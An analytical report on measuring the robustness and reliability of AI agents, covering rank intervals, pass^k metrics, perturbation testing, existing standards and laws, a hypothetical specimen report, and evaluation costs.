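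Opus's move from the largest loss to the smallest is more persuasive, since the gaps to the models at the other end are 9 and 10.5 points. But those gaps are only about 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors, because each compares two drops from single runs. Bai and colleagues conclude that robustness is a separate ability that clean scores do not fully capture. Their data fit that conclusion, but eight models with one run per condition are not enough to show which model is most robust.

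A small inconsistency in the published averages also changes the order of two models. The average column includes the clean score for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average covers only the perturbed conditions. This puts Haiku (34.6) below GLM-4.6V (35.2). Haiku ranks higher if both averages include the clean score or if both exclude it.

The ranking by success changes much more when perturbations lower some agents' scores far more than others'. Among Xu and colleagues' ten models on APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from first to seventh, and the rank correlation between clean and perturbed scores is 0.65.

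### Intervals on ranks

An agent's place in a ranking is an estimate, so it should have an interval too. One simple way to get the interval is to test each pair of agents for a significant difference. An agent's best plausible place is one more than the number of agents significantly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number significantly behind it. Evaluators can also resample the tasks thousands of times, rank the agents each time, and report the range that contains 95% of an agent's places.

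*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes enough data to compare how different metrics rank the same agents. The researchers tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and consulting, with 20 trials per task. A program checks the final state of the company's records, and a trial fails if the agent changed anything it should not have. The rankings below cover the 14 of these models that appear on the paper's leaderboard, but not the three other entries, which the researchers trained further.

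Their standard errors can also be used to estimate pass^2, which they do not list for every model. Multiplying a model's standard error by √507 gives the standard deviation of its success rates from task to task. If V is the square of that figure and μ is the model's pass@1, then with 20 trials per task

pass^2 = (20 × (μ² + V) − μ) / 19.

The table shows the top seven models. The intervals are for pass@1 ranks and are calculated as if each model's standard error were independent of the others.

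| Model | pass@1 | pass^2 (estimated) | Place, pass@1 | Place, pass^2 | Interval for pass@1 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 62.5% | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 55.7% | 2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 51.8% | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 49.0% | 4 | 5 | 3–6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 54.7% | 5 | 3 | 3–6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 44.4% | 6 | 6 | 4–6 |
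| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38.4% | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Astra and Sol are a real example of the pattern illustrated by agents A and B. Astra trails Sol by 3.6 points on pass@1 but leads it by about 2.9 on pass^2, because Astra tends to solve a task either nearly every time or almost never. The standard deviation of its success rates across tasks is 46 points, compared with 37 for Sol. A model with Astra's pass@1 would have a standard deviation of 49 points if it got the same result every time it attempted a given task.

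Run-to-run noise is too small to explain this reversal. The variance it adds to a model's average is (pass@1 − pass^2) divided by the number of trials, here 10,140, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points for Astra and 0.3 for Sol. The published standard errors are much larger, 2.0 and 1.7 points, because they also account for the choice of tasks. Astra's lead on pass^2 could easily disappear on another 507 tasks of the same kind.

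If only these 507 tasks matter, 20 trials per task are enough to separate every model from its neighbours in the ranking at the 5% level, testing one pair at a time. If the tasks are a sample of business work in general, only four of the 14 models have a definite rank. Li and colleagues likewise consider Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 indistinguishable overall.

Across all 14 models, pass@1 and the estimated pass^2 have a rank correlation of 0.98, so switching between them reorders only models that rank close together. Increasing k mostly widens existing gaps. For example, Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9.1 points on pass@1 and by 29.9 on pass^20 (47.5% against 17.6%).

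Changing the type of task matters more. The retail and travel rankings have a rank correlation of 0.81. Opus 5 ranks first overall but seventh on travel bookings, where it trails GPT-5.4 by 18 points, more than three standard errors. The reversals on Bank-World's multi-turn tasks had the same cause as the reversal between Astra and Sol, but they were based on 25 tasks, too few to settle the order.

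### Accuracy and reliability in the Princeton scores

Princeton's tracker lets readers compare accuracy with several reliability scores across 15 agents. With 15 agents, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.90 |
| Overall reliability | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.57 |
| Robustness, all three perturbations | 0.50 |
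| Robustness to rewording | 0.15 |

Ranking agents by overall reliability gives an order close to their ranking by accuracy, largely because of the predictability score. Ranking them by robustness to rewording gives an order almost unrelated to accuracy. An agent that solves only 27.6% of tasks ranks third on robustness to rewording, while the fourth most accurate agent, which solves 74.6%, ranks tenth.

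Some of that disagreement may be noise. Weak agents solve few clean tasks, so their robustness ratios are based on small numbers, and several scores differ by only 0.01. But two agents with similar accuracy have scores at opposite ends of the range. One solves 50.3% of tasks and scores 0.96 on rewording, while the other solves 52.8% and scores 0.76. A gap that large is harder to attribute to chance, although ruling chance out would require confidence intervals for the tracker's scores.

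Including agents with widely different accuracy also makes two rankings look more alike than they are among the agents a buyer would consider. The 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% accuracy, and almost any sensible metric will rank the strongest above the weakest. Among the six most accurate, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability falls to 0.43, which could easily occur by chance with so few agents.

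The most reliable of those six is 5.4 points less accurate than the most accurate one, and its overall reliability is only slightly higher (0.87 against 0.85). Weighting the eight underlying metrics equally changes which agent ranks first on reliability, so a buyer who chose the most reliable agent would be giving up accuracy for a lead that depends on how Princeton combined the scores.

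## What a robustness report should contain

An evaluator can make either agent A or agent B rank first by choosing which metric to publish. Readers can check that choice only if the report gives enough detail to calculate the other metrics. Existing checklists, standards and laws cover some of this detail, and the fullest list is in a working draft for financial firms.

### Existing checklists, standards and laws

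Guidance for people who build agent benchmarks mostly concerns whether the tests are valid. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether the tasks are sound, whether the checker grades responses correctly, and how the benchmark's creators report results. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. The checklist does not cover how an agent copes when a task changes.

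NIST, the American standards institute, released a draft guide called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) in January 2026. It describes preliminary, voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, in three parts that cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The draft focuses on capability and mentions robustness as another property that evaluators could measure in much the same way.

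In its practice-by-practice review of the draft, Princeton CITP asks that repeated runs be a basic requirement. The draft lets evaluators balance the number of trials per task against cost. The draft also discusses sensitivity to prompts, but the Princeton researchers want evaluators to vary the wording, data formats and tool faults systematically. They also ask for reports to include worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average, and for claims to distinguish agents whose work a person reviews from agents that act alone.

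Two other NIST documents are relevant to robustness. In AI 800-3, NIST applies a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The newest draft, from August 2026, does cover agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of one test for everyone.

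NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance recommends several trials per item, a measure of uncertainty, full logs and a stated method for combining trials, and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It does not cover agents, and refers evaluators to other sources for them, including the NIST draft, Zhu and colleagues' paper and the Princeton study of agent reliability.

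The standards bodies ISO and IEC have published more on the robustness of neural networks than on that of agents. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys ways to assess a network's robustness. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. These methods transfer poorly to agents because nobody can define such a range for all the ways a customer might word a request. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but Hsu and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the behaviour of any particular agent.

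The main legal duty comes from Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by people or other systems. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to include the level of robustness the provider tested. Neither article sets a robustness metric, a number of runs or a minimum score, so a provider could report one average over every perturbation.

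The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These duties would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not one that changes flight bookings.

American banks currently have less guidance. Hsu and colleagues note that the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance in April 2026. Hsu and colleagues' draft profile, which sets a minimum level for each metric, has the fullest list of robustness measures among these documents: success across runs, consistency across equivalent inputs, robustness to controlled perturbations, attempts at prohibited actions, and the frequency and severity of errors.

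### What evaluators publish now

Most published results lack even more basic information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and company reports. At least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

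Developers' reports were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported a result, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers 0.0%. Such pairs are rare, because only one party reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

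These fields cover only how the model was prompted and run. An entry could include all of them and still omit the number of runs and any perturbation, so readers can probably learn even less about robustness than the audit suggests.

A shared file format would make fuller reports easier to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides one, with software that converts results from common testing tools and leaderboards. Its public collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format can optionally store the output for each test item, and a reader needs these item-level results to calculate pass^k or a worst case. Reuel and colleagues trace every score to a benchmark, a subset of it and a metric. An evaluator could use the same structure for robustness by treating "reworded" as a subset and "pass^3" as a metric.

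### Items that every claim of robustness needs

The evaluator should choose the perturbations, their severity, the value of k and the definition of the worst case before the runs begin. NAAIMES calls such preregistration best practice. It matters particularly for robustness because there are so many metrics that an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the results can find one that favours almost any agent.

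The report should first identify the agent precisely enough for someone else to run it, including the model version, the provider, the temperature and reasoning settings, the scaffold version, the tools and permissions, the limits on steps and retries, and the dates of the evaluation. NAAIMES warns that two providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Mahmud and colleagues found that the same model could lose far more accuracy in one scaffold than in another.

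The dates show how old the results are. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), members of the group behind the reliability study recommend retesting agents regularly, because an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't capture.

Readers also need the number of tasks and runs, including any runs the evaluator excluded. Dropping every run that ended in a server error, for example, may remove failures that a more robust agent would have avoided. If only some agents finish the benchmark within the budget, the report should also list the missing tasks.

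A report should give clean accuracy with an interval and state whether the interval covers only the benchmark's tasks or the larger pool of similar tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks like agent A's ten, and A always solves 70 and always fails 30. Every repetition gives 70%, so the interval for those 100 tasks has zero width. The interval for the larger pool runs from 61% to 79%. A buyer needs the wider interval because the buyer's own requests are not in the benchmark.

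Every report should include pass^k and state the value of k, which should suit the intended use and preferably be smaller than the number of runs. With five clean runs per task, a task's pass^3 score can fall between 0 and 1, but its pass^5 score can only be 0 or 1. For agent B on 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.6 points for pass^3 and 4.7 for pass^5.

A robustness report should give accuracy under each type of perturbation separately, beside clean accuracy on the same tasks. An average over rewording and tool faults would hide that B loses twice as much accuracy to faults as to rewording. The report should also state the severity of each perturbation in terms readers can interpret. For tool faults, this is the share of calls that the agent sees fail after any automatic retries.

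The report should explain who or what wrote the variants, how many the evaluator rejected, who checked the rest and how often the checkers disagreed. The best evidence that a variant is solvable is that a person or another agent has solved it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to refine prompts on different items from those they report results on. The same applies to variants, so a developer who adjusts a scaffold until it handles 300 particular rewordings needs new rewordings for the published score.

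Finally, the evaluator should publish the raw outcomes in a file with one line per run. Each line should give the task, the condition, the variant, the run number, whether the agent succeeded, any rule it broke, the tokens it used and why the run ended. Readers can then calculate metrics that the evaluator left out. They can also recalculate scores when a formula changes, as the Princeton researchers' formula for outcome consistency did. The file can identify tasks by number, since publishing their text can help future models memorise the benchmark.

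Transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, are useful as well. Princeton CITP calls them a prerequisite for evaluating safety.

### Items that depend on the use

A worst-case score matters when a single wording or fault can do serious damage, or when every form of a request has to work. A report that includes one should state whether it is the worst outcome, the worst rate or the worst condition, and how many variants it covers. If it is the worst outcome over s runs, the report should also give clean pass^s for the same s.

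A report on any agent that can change records, send messages or spend money should count harmful failures separately. This is usually unnecessary for an agent that only reads files and drafts text for a person. The report should also give the number of runs, because even an agent with no harmful failures in 2,000 runs could have a harm rate of about 0.15%.

That limit rules out some claims. Princeton researchers expect autonomous agents in critical infrastructure to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the lower figure with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 for the higher one.

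Cost matters mainly to someone choosing between agents. It should appear per success as well as per run, separately for clean and perturbed tasks.

### A specimen report for agent B

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, and B succeeds on each with the probabilities given earlier. Each task has a clean version, three reworded variants and two variants with tool faults. The evaluator runs B five times on each clean version and three times on each variant.

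The table uses B's long-run averages as if they were the observed results. Its harm figures extend the earlier assumption that three-quarters of B's failures are harmful. The configuration, the checking procedure and the costs are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Agent B | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version 1.2 from its developer's service; temperature 0.7; scaffold version 3.1; 12 tools with write access to a test database; 50 steps at most; no automatic retries; September 7–11, 2026 | Any claim |
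| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks; 500 clean runs and 1,500 perturbed runs; no exclusions | Any claim |
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% (76.5–83.5) | Any claim |
| pass^3, clean | 51.2% (44.0–58.4) | Any claim |
| Accuracy, reworded | 70.0% (67.0–73.0), a drop of 10.0 points (5.4–14.6) | Any claim |
| Accuracy, tool faults | 60.0% (56.1–63.9), a drop of 20.0 points (14.7–25.3) | Any claim |
| Making and checking variants | A language model wrote 360 rewordings, and two reviewers rejected 60 that changed the request; one fault variant makes 10% of tool calls time out, and the other makes 10% return a server error | Any claim |
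| Raw outcomes | File of 2,000 lines, with transcripts | Any claim |
| Worst outcome over five variants | 12.3% (9.7–15.0), against a clean pass^5 of 32.8% (23.6–42.0) | Work in which every form of a request must succeed |
| Harmful failures | 15% of clean runs, 22.5% of reworded runs, 30% of runs with tool faults | Agents that can change records |
| Safe failures | 5% of clean runs, 7.5% of reworded runs, 10% of runs with tool faults | Agents that can change records |
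| Cost per success | $0.50 clean, $0.60 reworded, $0.90 with tool faults | Choosing between agents |

Of the 67.7-point gap between clean accuracy and the worst outcome, 47.2 points come from requiring five successes in a row and 20.5 come from the perturbations.

Separate rows also avoid an arbitrary choice of how to average. Perturbed accuracy would be 66% averaged over the five variants and 65% averaged over the two perturbation types, because there are more rewordings than fault variants. The gap would grow if the evaluator wrote ten more rewordings.

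This design is better for describing one agent than for comparing two similar ones. With five runs each, two agents as variable as B would have to differ by about seven points in clean accuracy for the difference to be detected with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level.

### The price and what to cut first

Five clean runs of 100 tasks make 500 episodes. Three runs on each of five variants make another 1,500, for a total of 2,000.

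The cost of an episode depends on the task. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs on software bugs, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, 2,000 episodes would use about 850 million tokens, which would cost about $850 at an average price of $1 per million tokens and about $4,300 at $5. Agent B's hypothetical runs cost $902 in total.

Reviewers' time may cost as much. If two reviewers each spend two minutes per rewording on 360 rewordings, they work 24 hours in total. The evaluator pays for this only once, since it can test later agents on the same rewordings.

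NAAIMES does not specify what evaluators with small budgets should cut first. Repeated runs on variants are a reasonable choice. The table shows how successive cuts change agent B's results.

| Design for 100 tasks | Episodes | Standard error, clean accuracy | Standard error, drop from rewording | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clean runs, five variants with three runs each | 2,000 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | Nothing |
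| Five clean runs, five variants with one run each | 1,000 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | Telling a hard variant from an unlucky run |
| Three clean runs, five variants with one run each | 800 | 2.3 points | 3.5 points | pass^k above k = 3 |
| Three clean runs, two variants with one run each | 500 | 2.3 points | 5.1 points | Most of the worst case |

The first cut halves the cost, and B's 10-point drop is still about three standard errors. With 500 episodes, the same drop is just under two standard errors, so the test would miss it about half the time. At that point, the evaluator should consider testing only one type of perturbation and claiming robustness only to that type.

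If an evaluation has to be made smaller, the number of tasks should be cut last. Suppose an agent's success probabilities across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 tasks and five clean runs per task, the standard error of its clean accuracy, as an estimate for similar tasks, is 3.4 points. Cutting to three runs per task saves 200 episodes and raises the standard error to 3.7 points. Cutting to 50 tasks instead saves 250 episodes and raises it to 4.8 points.

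NAAIMES recommends starting with a trial run of a few items to catch faults in the test itself. A team that discovers a broken checker after 2,000 episodes has to pay to run them again.

### Objections to a standard report

Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeated runs are a burden for organisations with little computing power, including universities like their own, but argue that poorly informed decisions cost more in the long run. This is convincing for a company about to let an agent issue refunds, because a few wrong refunds could exceed the $902. It is less convincing for a student who wants to compare ten agents, which would take 20,000 episodes, and who won't suffer the consequences of a bad decision. The student can still publish three clean runs per task and make no claim about robustness.

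Developers may also optimise for whatever the report contains. Some of this would be good, since an agent trained to raise its pass^3 may become more consistent. It becomes a problem if the agent learns the published rewordings instead of learning to handle rewording in general. Evaluators can test for this by writing new variants with the same procedure and comparing the agent's scores on the published and new ones. Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of test scenarios that changes over time. But outsiders can't inspect hidden variants for errors, so someone independent has to check them.

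Publishing several numbers together also exposes some tricks. For example, a developer can shrink the drop by lowering clean accuracy, but the same table would show that clean accuracy fell.

A standard introduced now might also lock in poor choices, because researchers still don't know how many repeats are enough or which perturbations best predict failures in real use. Hsu and colleagues plan to introduce their profile in phases, with a planned stopping point if the profiles prove too expensive or of little use. Princeton University researchers nevertheless want NIST to develop standard protocols for repeated runs and perturbations, because results from different evaluators are otherwise hard to compare.

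The objection is strong against requiring a score but weaker against requiring a record of raw outcomes, because later researchers can use that record to apply a better metric to old runs. They can't recover results for a perturbation that nobody tested, so the list of perturbation types is most likely to become outdated. A standard could have evaluators name and justify the types they used, without prescribing a list.

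Getting evaluators to use the report may be the hardest problem. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted forms and checklists that they must fill in by hand, partly because they duplicate work already done for other documents. The software that runs an agent could write most of the minimum report automatically, including the configuration, run counts, costs and outcomes. Evaluators would then have to write only a few items, mainly how they made and checked the variants.
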